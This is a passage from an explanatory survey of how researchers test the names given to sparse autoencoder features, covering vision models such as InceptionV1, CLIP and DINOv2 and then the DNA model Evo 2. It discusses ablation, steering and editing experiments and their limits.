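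Liu and Deng then removed 100 semantic features per layer, each on the text where it fires most strongly. The score of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a matched feature that had failed the test changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13. Many other features influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, a role that a name like "legal terms" doesn't describe. Removing features that the researchers' analysis had flagged as directing this attention changed it far more than removing matched controls did.

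One strong example of a feature's effect cannot show whether the effect is the same in other contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in up to 64 different contexts and recorded how the model's score for every possible next token changed. The changes from each removal form a vector with one entry per token. If a feature has one consistent effect, these vectors should point in nearly the same direction, so the average cosine similarity between pairs should be close to 1.

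They expected the answer to depend on what the feature is for. A feature for the fact that a city is in France could push the output the same way each time, but a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word cannot, because the word varies. To find features of the factual kind, they searched automatically for ones that help change which country the model assigns to a city. For the other kind, they chose features that are almost always active during tasks such as copying, applying an invented rule or translating a word.

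The model relies on the copying and rule-following features. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of words, and the model has to give the right label when one of the sets appears among other words. Removing nine features of a TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at about 94% on average. But only 3 of the 239 copying and rule-following features across three types of SAE had a consistent direction of effect, which is roughly what one would expect if the features support an operation whose result changes with the prompt.

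The factual features were more surprising. Of the 10,632 for which Hoang and colleagues had enough data, 25 had effects in one consistent direction. About a fifth had effects that varied within a few dimensions, and most of the rest had no clear structure. The way they selected these features may exaggerate the result. For a single attribute, they selected 12,900 of the ReLU SAE's roughly 65,000 features, and many of those probably have little to do with countries. The results also come from one layer of one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and from removing features at their natural strength. Raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum is a different intervention, and it can have an obvious effect on a whole conversation even if removing the feature from ordinary text would change the next word differently each time.

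## Colour, texture and curves in vision models

Simple visual properties are much easier to vary than the property behind a name like "legal terms", because nobody can make a text slightly more legal and leave the rest of it unchanged. A short program can draw a curve, then rotate it, bend it more tightly or recolour it, one change at a time. A researcher can show each version to a network, record how strongly a feature fires and plot the result as a response curve. The researcher knows the exact angle of every drawing, so nobody has to label anything. The researcher can also test recall, which was missing for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, by drawing curves at every angle and seeing where the feature stays off.

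### Response curves for neurons

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) used a method from visual neuroscience to study ten neurons in layer 3b of the image classifier InceptionV1. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation. The most effective drawings of curves raised a neuron's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on real images. As a curve rotated away from a neuron's preferred orientation, that neuron's response faded gradually and another neuron's response grew. Changing the curve's colour had little effect on the response.

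Drawings can also test whether these neurons detect curves or respond to any edge at the right angle. The researchers drew corners made of two straight lines and rounded them off step by step. The neurons responded more strongly as the corner became more like a curve, which favours "curve" over "edge" as a description, although they also responded partially to straight edges. Barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes moved the response by several standard deviations, so a graph of the response based on drawings that differ by large steps may look smoother than it should.

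The results were less clear for photographs. One researcher sorted over 800 images by whether they contained a suitable curve, without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had fired on them. When the neuron fired strongly, the image reliably contained a curve. But it rarely fires strongly, and the researchers estimated that it would respond weakly or not at all to most images with a curve. They attributed this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, so they did not report precision or recall.

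### The missing curve detectors

The ten neurons leave some orientations poorly covered. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, partly fill these gaps. If the network uses superposition, combinations of neurons might detect the missing orientations, and studying neurons one at a time would not reveal them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used SAEs to look for them.

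Gorton trained L1-penalised SAEs on InceptionV1's five earliest layers, using dictionaries two to eight times as large as the layers. The network produces an activation for each position in an image. Gorton sampled ten positions per image and favoured those with large activations, since most positions show plain background and produce small ones. In layer 3b, Gorton trained the SAE only on the neurons with 5 × 5 filters, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors.

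Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations that no neuron covered. Gorton tested both kinds with drawn curves of varying orientation and radius, and plotted features and neurons on the same scale. Gorton also used images synthesised to activate a feature, and photographs from ten equal intervals of activation between zero and the feature's maximum.

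The SAE also divided up neurons that had been hard to name. It replaced a neuron in 3b that prefers boundaries with fur on one side with two features, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur. A double-curve neuron was split into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which Gorton suspected was an error by the SAE. In two more SAEs with a higher L1 penalty, the leftover feature's maximum fell while the single-curve features became stronger. The penalty shrinks all values, which could explain the fall but not the growth, so the result supports Gorton's suspicion. It also means that the choice of penalty affects whether a double-curve feature appears at all.

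Gorton calls the study a "very early report". It gives examples rather than a systematic survey, and includes no steering or removal tests. Gorton later added experiments on the whole of layer 3b, which showed that many features spread across neurons with different filter sizes. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5 × 5 neurons. The original SAE for that layer therefore captured only part of many features.

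### How many curve detectors are there?

Later work casts doubt on whether these curve detectors were "missing". Suppose a network represents a curve's orientation as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has directions spaced evenly around that circle. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the SAE's activations. If the point lies exactly on one of the directions, the sum is 1. If it lies halfway between two directions, the SAE needs both, and the sum is 1/cos(δ/2), where δ is the angle between neighbours. This worst case is 1.41 with 4 directions, 1.05 with 10 and 1.01 with 20. Since more directions lower the penalty, an SAE with spare features will divide the circle more finely. One would expect it to fill the gaps between the orientations that neurons detect, whether or not the network has separate detectors there.

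In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative on the same curves. Their method groups directions into blocks and limits how many blocks are active at once, but lets the values inside an active block vary freely. A single block of 16 directions covered curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through 360°, the block's contribution to the activation moved around a closed loop. About 59% of the variance in this contribution came from a component that repeats once per full turn, 18% from one that repeats twice and 12% from one that repeats three times. The component that repeats twice has the same value when the curve is rotated by 180°.

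Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate SAE features are an artifact of the method, not a property of the network. This is convincing for the number of features, and resembles the splitting of "San Francisco" into eleven features. It is less convincing as a claim that the network does not divide curves by orientation, because the network's own curve neurons each cover one range of orientations, and later layers take input from them. "Fires on curves at about this angle" can therefore be an accurate name for a feature even if the network has no fixed number of curve detectors.

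If a feature is named after a simple shape, rotating the image is another way to check the name. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, but a curve doesn't. For *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton trained a variant of the SAE that takes the activation for one image and predicts the activations for 16 rotations of it and their mirror images. Each feature has a separate direction for each version of the image, and comparing these directions shows the feature's symmetry. In Gorton's examples, the directions for a line feature matched after 180°, while those for curve features matched only after a full turn, as expected from their names.

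Response curves also work for newer models and for properties other than shape. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects while moving a simulated sun around them, and gave the images to DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. They found one block whose strength followed the true brightness of the scene at every height of the sun, and another whose strength followed the amount of shadow. Both responded on all twelve objects, so they don't depend on one shape. However, the researchers picked these two blocks from the dictionary because they followed the lighting in these renders, so the match would be stronger evidence if it held on new objects.

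### One code for three models

If several networks learn the same visual features, a name established for a feature in one might be useful in another. This is part of the argument for transferring evidence between domains. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features by training one SAE on three models at once. All three divide an image into patches and produce an activation for each patch, but they learned from different tasks. ViT learned to label photographs, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and DINOv2 learned without labels, by making its outputs for different views of an image agree and by filling in hidden patches.

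The researchers used activations from each model's final layer and lined up the patches so that all three described the same part of the image. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The same images go through all three models, which gives three activations for each patch: a₁, a₂ and a₃.
2. The procedure picks one model i at random. That model's encoder turns its activation into a code z with 6,144 numbers, of which TopK keeps only the largest.
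3. Three decoders, one for each model, try to rebuild all three activations from that one code.
4. The procedure adds up the three errors and adjusts the encoder and decoder of model i.

In symbols:

z = TopK(Wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ))

âⱼ = Dⱼz, for j = 1, 2, 3

loss = ‖a₁ − â₁‖ + ‖a₂ − â₂‖ + ‖a₃ − â₃‖

In practice the researchers used the sum of absolute differences as the error, which they found gave more interpretable features. Each feature, such as number 500, is one position in the code and has three directions, one in each decoder. If SigLIP's encoder switches on feature 500, DINOv2's decoder adds its own direction number 500 to the reconstruction. Each decoder is trained only on codes that its own model produced, so training mainly adapts the encoders to produce codes that the other decoders can use.

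### What the researchers measured

The table gives several of the results for each model. A firing is shared if the feature is on in all three models for the same patch. The last row compares the feature directions with those of ordinary SAEs, each trained on a single model. A pair of directions matches if its cosine similarity is above 0.5.

| Measure | DINOv2 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
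| Variance explained, photographs of textures | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Share of firings that are shared | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Directions also found by a separate SAE | 26% | 23% | 38% |

A code made from one model's activations also explained some of the variance in the other two models' activations, though less than in the first model's. This measures the information the models share and doesn't depend on how anyone names the features.

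To find out whether a feature belongs to one model or to all of them, Thasarathan and colleagues computed its firing entropy. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of a feature's firings that come from each model, then

firing entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

This score is 1 when all three models use the feature equally often, 0.63 when two use it equally and the third never does, and 0 when only one uses it. More than 1,000 features had values near 1, and a second group lay around 0.6. But a feature could score 1 by firing equally often on completely different patches in each model. The share of firings that occur in all three models at once avoids this problem, and it shows much less agreement. It was between 50% and 80% for roughly the 100 most important features, but overall, when a feature fired in DINOv2, it was inactive in at least one of the other models almost three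 times out of four.

"Important" here refers to a feature's energy, the squared length of its average contribution to the reconstruction. Energy had a correlation of 0.63 with the number of shared firings across all features, and 0.89 among features with at least 1,000 shared firings. Thasarathan and colleagues infer that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a feature that fires twice as often at the same strength has four times the energy and also has more chances to coincide with firings in the other models. Energy also measures a feature's contribution to the SAE's reconstruction, which may differ from its effect on the model's output.

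### What the pictures add

The feature names are based on pictures. The main set shows eight features that the researchers selected from the 100 with the most energy, and highlights where each one fires. They include the colours yellow and blue, thin wiry objects, bolts, dog faces without the eyes, open animal jaws, and the faces of animals in a group. Other examples include textures such as shell, wood and tiling. The pictures make it plausible that the dictionary ranges from colours to whole objects, but we can't tell from them how many of the 6,144 features are this clear. There are no labels, so none of the names has a measured precision or recall.

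For each model, the researchers also synthesised an image that activates a chosen feature as strongly as possible. For a feature they call "brown grass", the highlighted regions in photographs are grass, but some of the synthesised images contain birds. Animals may also influence the feature, in which case the name is incomplete.

Other pictures show features that fire almost only in DINOv2, such as one for lines that converge towards a vanishing point. A feature specific to SigLIP fires on star shapes and the word "star". The training loss discourages features that help only one model, so joint training probably didn't create these. But SigLIP may represent perspective through other features, just as Claude 3 Sonnet could do for New York City.

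### Training that rewards agreement

The bias is the opposite for shared features. A feature that helps to rebuild all three activations lowers three parts of the loss, while one that helps only DINOv2 lowers one part. Since the code has a fixed number of places, training favours the shared feature. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Finding many shared features is therefore weaker evidence than finding features that fire on the same patches in three separately trained dictionaries, where training did not reward agreement.

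Joint training could even link different concepts, because SigLIP's encoder learns to produce codes from which DINOv2's activations can be rebuilt. If birds in the training photographs usually stand in brown grass, one position in the code could have a direction for birds in one model and a direction for grass in another, and still reduce the error in both. The birds in the "brown grass" images fit this explanation but don't prove it.

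In the comparison with separate SAEs, which comes closest to a test, between 23% and 38% of the directions had a match, while none of the random directions did. The features with the most shared firings matched better than average. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that the remaining directions may be concepts that only joint training uncovers, but they may equally be compromises between the three models. Comparing two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model would give a more useful baseline than random directions, because those SAEs may not fully match each other either.

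*SPARC* (2025) makes the related criticism that encoding the activations of one randomly chosen model at a time can lead to features that fire inconsistently across models. The low proportion of firings shared between models fits this. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that the universal SAE shares only the numbering of its features, since each model keeps its own directions. Their version first converts all the models' activations to the same length, then learns one set of shared directions and a private set for each model. On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared directions alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. But their loss has the same bias towards agreement, because it favours reconstructing as much as possible from the shared directions and using the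 same features for the same patch across models.

### Green, leafy, plant or background

Suppose the image patches that activate a feature most strongly all show green leaves. The feature could represent green, leafy texture, plants or background vegetation, and more patches of the same kind wouldn't show which. A black-and-white photograph of a fern would test whether the feature depends on colour. A smooth cactus would test whether it responds to plants without leafy texture, and a close-up of a leaf would test whether it responds only to vegetation in the background. The strongest patches seldom include such cases because these properties usually occur together in ordinary photographs.

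Cammarata and colleagues found the same problem with neuron 379. Many of the images that activate it most strongly show clocks, and only further tests showed that it responds to the curve of the rim. Sometimes a single photograph happens to include the comparison needed to distinguish between two explanations. The universal SAE's "blue" feature picks out a checkerboard pattern in a picture of bottle caps, which suggests that it responds to the colour and not the object.

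Drawings on a blank background can also mislead, because they contain only the properties that the researcher thought to vary, so researchers need to check them against photographs. In drawings, a neuron in the next layer of InceptionV1 seemed to detect upward curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it fires on the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues think "tilted circle in three dimensions" is the better description, and say that choosing between an abstract shape and a real object is partly a matter of judgement at this depth in the network.

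The highlighted patches can also mislead in models like CLIP, which matches images to captions. Each layer mixes information between patches, so a feature can fire on one patch because of something elsewhere in the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "despair". In one image it fires most strongly on a patch of floor, but tracing the signal back through the network points to spilled pills. Another feature, which seemed to detect an open mouth, also depended on the eyes and nose.

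To check their tracing method, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added back patches of the original one at a time. The feature's activation recovered faster when they began with the patches that tracing ranked highest than when they began with the patches where the feature had fired most. They also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Cases where a feature fired most on patches that didn't match its cause were rare before layer 9 but rose to about 14% of features at layer 22. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, but the trend makes sense because information mixes further with each layer. The universal SAE's pictures come from final layers, where the risk of such a mismatch is probably high. In the early layers of InceptionV1, each position receives information from only a small part of the image, which is another reason curves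 were a favourable case.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early layers often fire on just a few patches, so whole images reveal little and the patches themselves need to be shown. If two properties always occur together, even these patches can't show which one a feature responds to. Testing that requires changing the image or the feature. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) alters a feature and reconstructs an image from the altered activations. Editing experiments on CLIP and DINOv2 also measure how such changes affect the model's output.

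## Changing image features in CLIP and DINOv2 to see what the model does

Researchers can change a feature inside the network to see how it affects the output, or change the image to see what activates the feature. If a name such as "blue feathers" is accurate, the results of both tests should match it.

Most of these experiments use CLIP, which learned to give each image and its caption similar lists of numbers, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

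### Brazil, car crashes and lamps

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on CLIP and another on DINOv2, using patch activations from layer 11 of 12. Each SAE has 24,576 features, and the training images came from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs.

One CLIP feature fires on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another fires on car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The images for each feature share few colours or shapes, so "Brazil" and "crash" describe the features better than any visual pattern would.

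Stevens and colleagues then looked for counterparts in DINOv2's dictionary. They found a feature that fires on the Brazilian pictures, but its strongest examples in ImageNet were lamps. The closest match for "crash" did not fire reliably on the crash pictures. They conclude that CLIP learns from captions to group images by meaning, which a model trained on images alone does not learn to do.

The explanation is plausible, since captions often mention countries and accidents. But the evidence comes from a handful of features, and the search ran only from CLIP to DINOv2. A search in the other direction might have found concepts that CLIP lacks, such as the universal SAE's perspective feature, which appeared almost only in DINOv2. DINOv2 could also represent Brazil through a combination of features. Training a probe on its activations for labelled pictures of Brazil would test this more directly.

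### Editing one feature

To test a name, Stevens and colleagues edit the activation of each patch as follows:

1. Encode the activation x into a code f, and decode it into the reconstruction x̂.
2. Save the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change one number in the code, which gives a new code f′.
4. Decode f′ into a new reconstruction x̂′.
5. Add the saved error back: x′ = x̂′ + e.
6. Compare the output for x′ with the output for x.

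Without step 5, the output might change just because the SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. With it, the errors cancel. If the edit changes only feature j, whose direction is dⱼ, then

x′ = x + (f′ⱼ − fⱼ) dⱼ

For example, setting a "blue feathers" feature from 3 to 0 subtracts 3 times its direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

For the bird experiments, the researchers trained a simple classifier on CLIP's summary of each image to choose among 200 species. It was right on 79.9% of the validation images. They selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay, found a feature whose strongest examples show blue feathers, and reduced it. The prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing a feature for a black necklace changed the prediction from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace. Suppressing a feature for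 yellow feathers changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing one for red feathers changed it from purple finch to field sparrow.

Each new species fits the name of the feature. But these are four demonstrations, and Stevens and colleagues don't report how often such edits work or compare them with an edit that ought to fail. Any edit that lowers the score for "blue jay" enough will make the model predict the runner-up, which is probably a similar bird. Subtracting a random direction of the same length would show how often an arbitrary edit produces an equally sensible answer.

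The other experiments use segmentation, the task of labelling each part of an image. A simple classifier assigned each DINOv2 patch to one of 151 classes. It scored 35.1% on a measure that divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, then averages over classes. In one scene, the researchers found a feature for sand and suppressed it in every patch. The classifier relabelled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" and "water", and the other labels hardly changed.

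Stevens and colleagues take this as evidence that features are independent in practice, but the formula above supports a weaker conclusion. Wherever the sand feature is off, fⱼ is already zero, so setting it to zero does not directly change those patches. They can change only because the model's last layer still mixes information between patches. The stable surroundings therefore mostly confirm that the feature was off there, which is evidence of precision within one image. A harder test would be to push the feature below zero everywhere, which the researchers' interactive tool allows.

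Similar edits removed a painting and a toilet from the segmentation. Suppressing a "car" feature also removed a van, so that name is a little too narrow. The researchers say they can also suppress "grass", but they show no example. They don't compare segmentation scores before and after the edit for any feature.

### How many features can steer CLIP?

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report a count rather than individual examples. They trained SAEs with 49,152 features on every layer of a small CLIP model. As the output, they used the probability CLIP gives each of 5,000 words when it compares them with an image. They then set a feature to 150 on every patch (higher values had no further effect) and recorded how the probabilities changed.

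The researchers computed their steerability score by squaring the change in each word's probability, averaging over images and summing over words. If a feature moves all the probability to one word, the score is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over n words, each word contributes (1/n)², so the score is about 1/n. They counted a feature as steerable if its score was above 0.1, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than ten words.

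Joseph and colleagues sampled 12,000 features in layer 11, and 1,322 of them (11%) passed. The share was generally 10% to 15% in the deeper layers. About 100 of the 1,322 moved all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". The features that didn't pass had little effect or spread the probability over many words, sometimes thousands. The researchers suggest that some of these don't affect the output, some work only together with other features, and some represent concepts that the vocabulary has no word for.

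The score doesn't measure whether a feature's name is accurate. The researchers point out that a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally can still score well. Setting a feature to 150 on every patch raises the same doubt as the extreme value in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment.

About the same share of the model's own coordinates as of the SAE's features were steerable, but the features covered more words. A quarter of the features in layer 11 gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and a quarter of the coordinates to about 50. But a quarter of the features is about 12,000, while a quarter of the coordinates is 192, so each coordinate reached more words on average than each feature. Because the SAE provides many more directions to choose from, 12,000 random directions would have been a fairer comparison.

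### Suppressing hair colour, backgrounds and written text

Joseph and colleagues also tested whether removing features could correct CLIP's mistakes. CLIP's classification of a face as male or female may depend on hair colour. They selected the features that were more active on average for blond people than for others and set them to zero. They did this one layer at a time and measured accuracy on the group for which CLIP did worst.

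The worst group's accuracy improved at every layer, most at layers 7 and 8, where it rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. In a second task, CLIP had to tell waterbirds from land birds on misleading backgrounds. The best result was at layer 2, where accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6%, and the worst group didn't improve at seven of the twelve layers. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse properties such as backgrounds are easier to separate early in the network and local ones such as hair later, though two tasks are limited evidence for this.

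The gains are also small. The worst-group percentages for faces all fit a group of 180 images, which would make the improvement at layers 7 and 8 six more correct answers. The researchers also chose the best-performing SAE for each layer. When they allowed accuracy in other groups to drop by up to 4%, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7% for faces and 36.6% for birds. Zeroing the model's own coordinates, selected in the same way, had almost no effect, so the SAE isolated these properties better than the coordinates did.

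The results are stronger for text written on an image. If the word "tiger" is written across a photograph of something else, CLIP may label the photograph as a tiger. To find the responsible features, the researchers compared ImageNet photographs with copies that had text added. They selected the features that were more active on the copies, along with others that had similar directions, and removed all 495, about 1% of the dictionary. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on three other collections of images with misleading text. Defense-Prefix, a rival method, inserts a learned token before the class name in CLIP's text input.

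| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Removing SAE features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Removing the features cut errors from 46% to 21% in the last collection, and from 34% to 28% and from 37% to 33% in the other two. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. The paper claims state-of-the-art performance, but the SAE method used alone beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point. The result is still better evidence than the bird examples, because the effect holds on images that weren't used to choose the features. It supports the claim that these 495 features together carry written text, but it is weak evidence about any one of them.

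Joseph and colleagues cite work by Daujotas that used SAE features from CLIP to change the output of a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. Unintended changes are visible in the picture, which is an advantage of this method. But the picture also depends on the diffusion model, so it is only indirect evidence about how CLIP uses the feature.

### The monosemanticity score

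Checking thousands of features by editing them one at a time takes a lot of work, so researchers would like a score that they can compute automatically. Pach and colleagues proposed one in 2025, the monosemanticity score. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe it as the similarity between the images that strongly activate a feature, weighted by activation. Write aᵢ for the feature's activation on image i, and sᵢⱼ for the similarity of images i and j. Then, summing over all pairs of images,

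score = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 on images A and B and at 0.5 on image C. A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and C has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. The pair A and B has weight 1, and the other two pairs each have weight 0.5. The score is (0.9 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.6. This is higher than the plain average of the three similarities, 0.5, because C activates the feature weakly and so counts for less.

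A feature can get a high score without representing one clear concept. Klotz and colleagues matched a feature to the label "sports ball" and found that its four strongest images were all about tennis. Those images are similar, but the feature might track the ball, the court or tennis in general. The score can also be too low when a feature represents one concept across images that look very different. CLIP's "crash" feature, for example, fires on both photographs and cartoons. Stevens and colleagues found that DINOv2 does not group crashes across styles, so a score based on DINOv2's image similarities would penalise the CLIP feature for this interesting ability.

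Pach and colleagues checked their score against human judgements. But Klotz and colleagues found that its average over a dictionary was about the same for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. The score was designed for single features, so it may not be suited to averaging. Even so, a high average is poor evidence that training found meaningful features.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the monosemanticity score with automated naming. To adapt Cunningham and colleagues' procedure from text to images, they had a model caption each part of an image and gave the captions to the language model. Across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and image collection, the two scores showed no clear relationship. The combination with the highest monosemanticity score (0.106) had a naming score of 0.16, while the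 one with the highest naming score (0.43) had a monosemanticity score of 0.001.

This doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong. Captions leave out visual detail, and many of the resulting names were generic. In a check with 16 people, the naming scores for individual images correlated at 0.62 with people's scores on the same task. But the check covered only two features and 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87.

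### Changing the image instead

Klotz and colleagues propose using existing human labels for images. They used a set of bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and a set of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on CLIP's and DINOv2's summaries of these images.

For each attribute, a search procedure builds a group of up to three features to cover the images that have it. The procedure picks the feature that best matches the attribute, sets aside the images that feature fires on, and picks another for the remaining images. It stops when adding a feature no longer improves F1. The group counts as on if any of its features is on. Suppose six images have the attribute and two features each fire only on a different three of them. Each feature alone has a precision of 1, a recall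 of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, while the pair has an F1 of 1.

A group that is on whenever any of its features is on suits a concept that the dictionary has divided into cases, as happened with San Francisco, but not a concept that requires two features at once. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which an SAE might split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A group made of those two features would also be on for striped wings and plain bellies.

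A group can match an attribute well because it responds to another property that usually accompanies that attribute. The researchers therefore used an image generator to edit one property at a time, for example changing a bird's solid breast to a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a street. After automatic and manual checks, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. When an edit changes solid to spotted, the test adds one point if the group for "spotted" turns on and another if the group for "solid" turns off, and subtracts points for changes in the wrong direction. Scene edits only remove objects, so a scene pair can score at most one point.

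Unlike the monosemanticity score, this test gave trained SAEs clearly higher scores than untrained ones, which scored close to zero. It also showed that SAE features can match the labels well and still respond poorly to edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On scene images, most types of SAE trained on CLIP also responded less well at the largest sizes. On DINOv2 the decline was usually milder, and one type of SAE kept improving on bird images as the dictionary grew.

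Klotz et al. recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but large dictionaries may simply need more data than the bird SAEs had, which was one activation for each of a few thousand images. Stevens et al. and Joseph et al. used dictionaries 6 to 12 times as large as the largest in this test and trained on the patches of over a million photographs, so the recommendation may not apply to them.

In the edited pairs, features matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers consider this low, and imperfect edits explain part of it, since people in a blind check rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter. But the changes spread further than in the sand example, where everything outside the sand stayed the same.

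### Local patches and the whole image

Even when a feature's name is well tested, we may not know how much of the image the feature depends on. A feature called "dog" might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond only to a patch of fur. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tried to measure this in *Beyond Semantics* for SAEs on the final layer of three CLIP models.

Their test takes the five images on which a feature is strongest and makes two crops of each, one shifted diagonally by one patch relative to the other. The overlapping patches have identical pixels, so the crops differ only in the positions of those patches and in a narrow strip at the edge. A feature that responds to local content should activate on the same patches in both crops. The score is the average distance the activation would have to move to turn one activation map into the other, divided by the diagonal of the overlap.

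In the smallest model, the overlap is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4. If a feature's activation moves to a patch 3 columns and 4 rows away, the distance is 5 and the score is 5 / 18.4 = 0.27. In this model, Ro and colleagues called features that scored above 0.14 global and the rest local. They set each model's threshold where its scores seemed to separate into groups. With these thresholds, 29%, 15% and 32% of the features in the three models were global.

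Global features fire mainly on outlier tokens, a few patches with unusually large activations. Earlier research found that these tokens often lie in plain background areas, where the network stores information about the whole image instead of local detail. This could explain why CLIP's "despair" feature fired on a patch of floor and not on the pills.

To see what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues removed it from the activations and trained new classifiers on what remained. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and the overlap score for segmentation.

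| Model | Task | All features | Without global | Without local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | Classification | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| | Segmentation | 25.9% | 26.0% | 11.7% |
| CLIP-L/14 | Classification | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| | Segmentation | 26.7% | 26.4% | 13.9% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | Classification | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| | Segmentation | 24.9% | 24.0% | 15.5% |

Segmentation depends heavily on the local features, as expected for a task that labels patches. Some of the drop may occur only because the local group is two to six times as large as the global one. Removing a random group of the same size would help separate the effect of group size from that of feature type. The classification results are harder to explain. Removing the global features improved accuracy in all three models, and removing only the local features also improved it in the third. Because each test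 used a new classifier, the experiment measures how easily a simple classifier can use the remaining information. The edits by Stevens and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues try to show which features CLIP itself relies on, but this experiment doesn't.

The test also can't fully settle the question about "dog". It measures whether a feature stays in place when the image shifts, not how large an area the feature depends on. A feature that needs the whole animal but always fires on the head would stay on the head in both crops and count as local. The "open mouth" feature that also depended on the eyes and nose could count as local for the same reason. Covering or replacing the rest of the dog while leaving the highlighted patch unchanged would show whether the feature depends on more than that patch.

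## Evo 2: genome features and the prophage test

Anyone can look at the photographs that activate an image feature and guess what it responds to, such as dogs. But even experts struggle to read DNA, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, as the interpretability company Goodfire points out in *Interpreting Evo 2*. Researchers therefore use genome annotations, which map genes and other known elements, to help name the features of DNA models. Biologists compile these annotations from laboratory experiments, comparisons with known sequences and prediction software.

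### Predicting the next base

DNA sequences are written in four letters, one for each base. A DNA language model learns to predict each base from the ones before it, much as a text model predicts the next word. If the model gives probability p to the base that comes next, the loss at that position is −ln p. Giving each of the four bases equal probability produces a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and giving the correct base a probability of 0.7 lowers the loss to about 0.36.

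The model must learn regularities in DNA to get a low average loss, and many of these have biological causes. Cells read a protein-coding gene in groups of three bases, called codons. Changing the third base of a codon often leaves the protein unchanged, so that base is freer to vary. A model can make better predictions if it has detected that it is in a gene and which position of the codon it is at.

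Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe the model behind most of this work in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They trained one version with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion bases of DNA and another with 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion. The data include bacteria, plants, animals and the viruses that infect bacteria, but exclude viruses that infect organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The researchers used no gene labels in training, although they favoured DNA in and around genes. When they changed single bases near the start of a gene, changes in the start codon sharply lowered the probability Evo 2 gave the sequence. In each codon after that, changing the third base lowered the probability least.

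### From annotations to names

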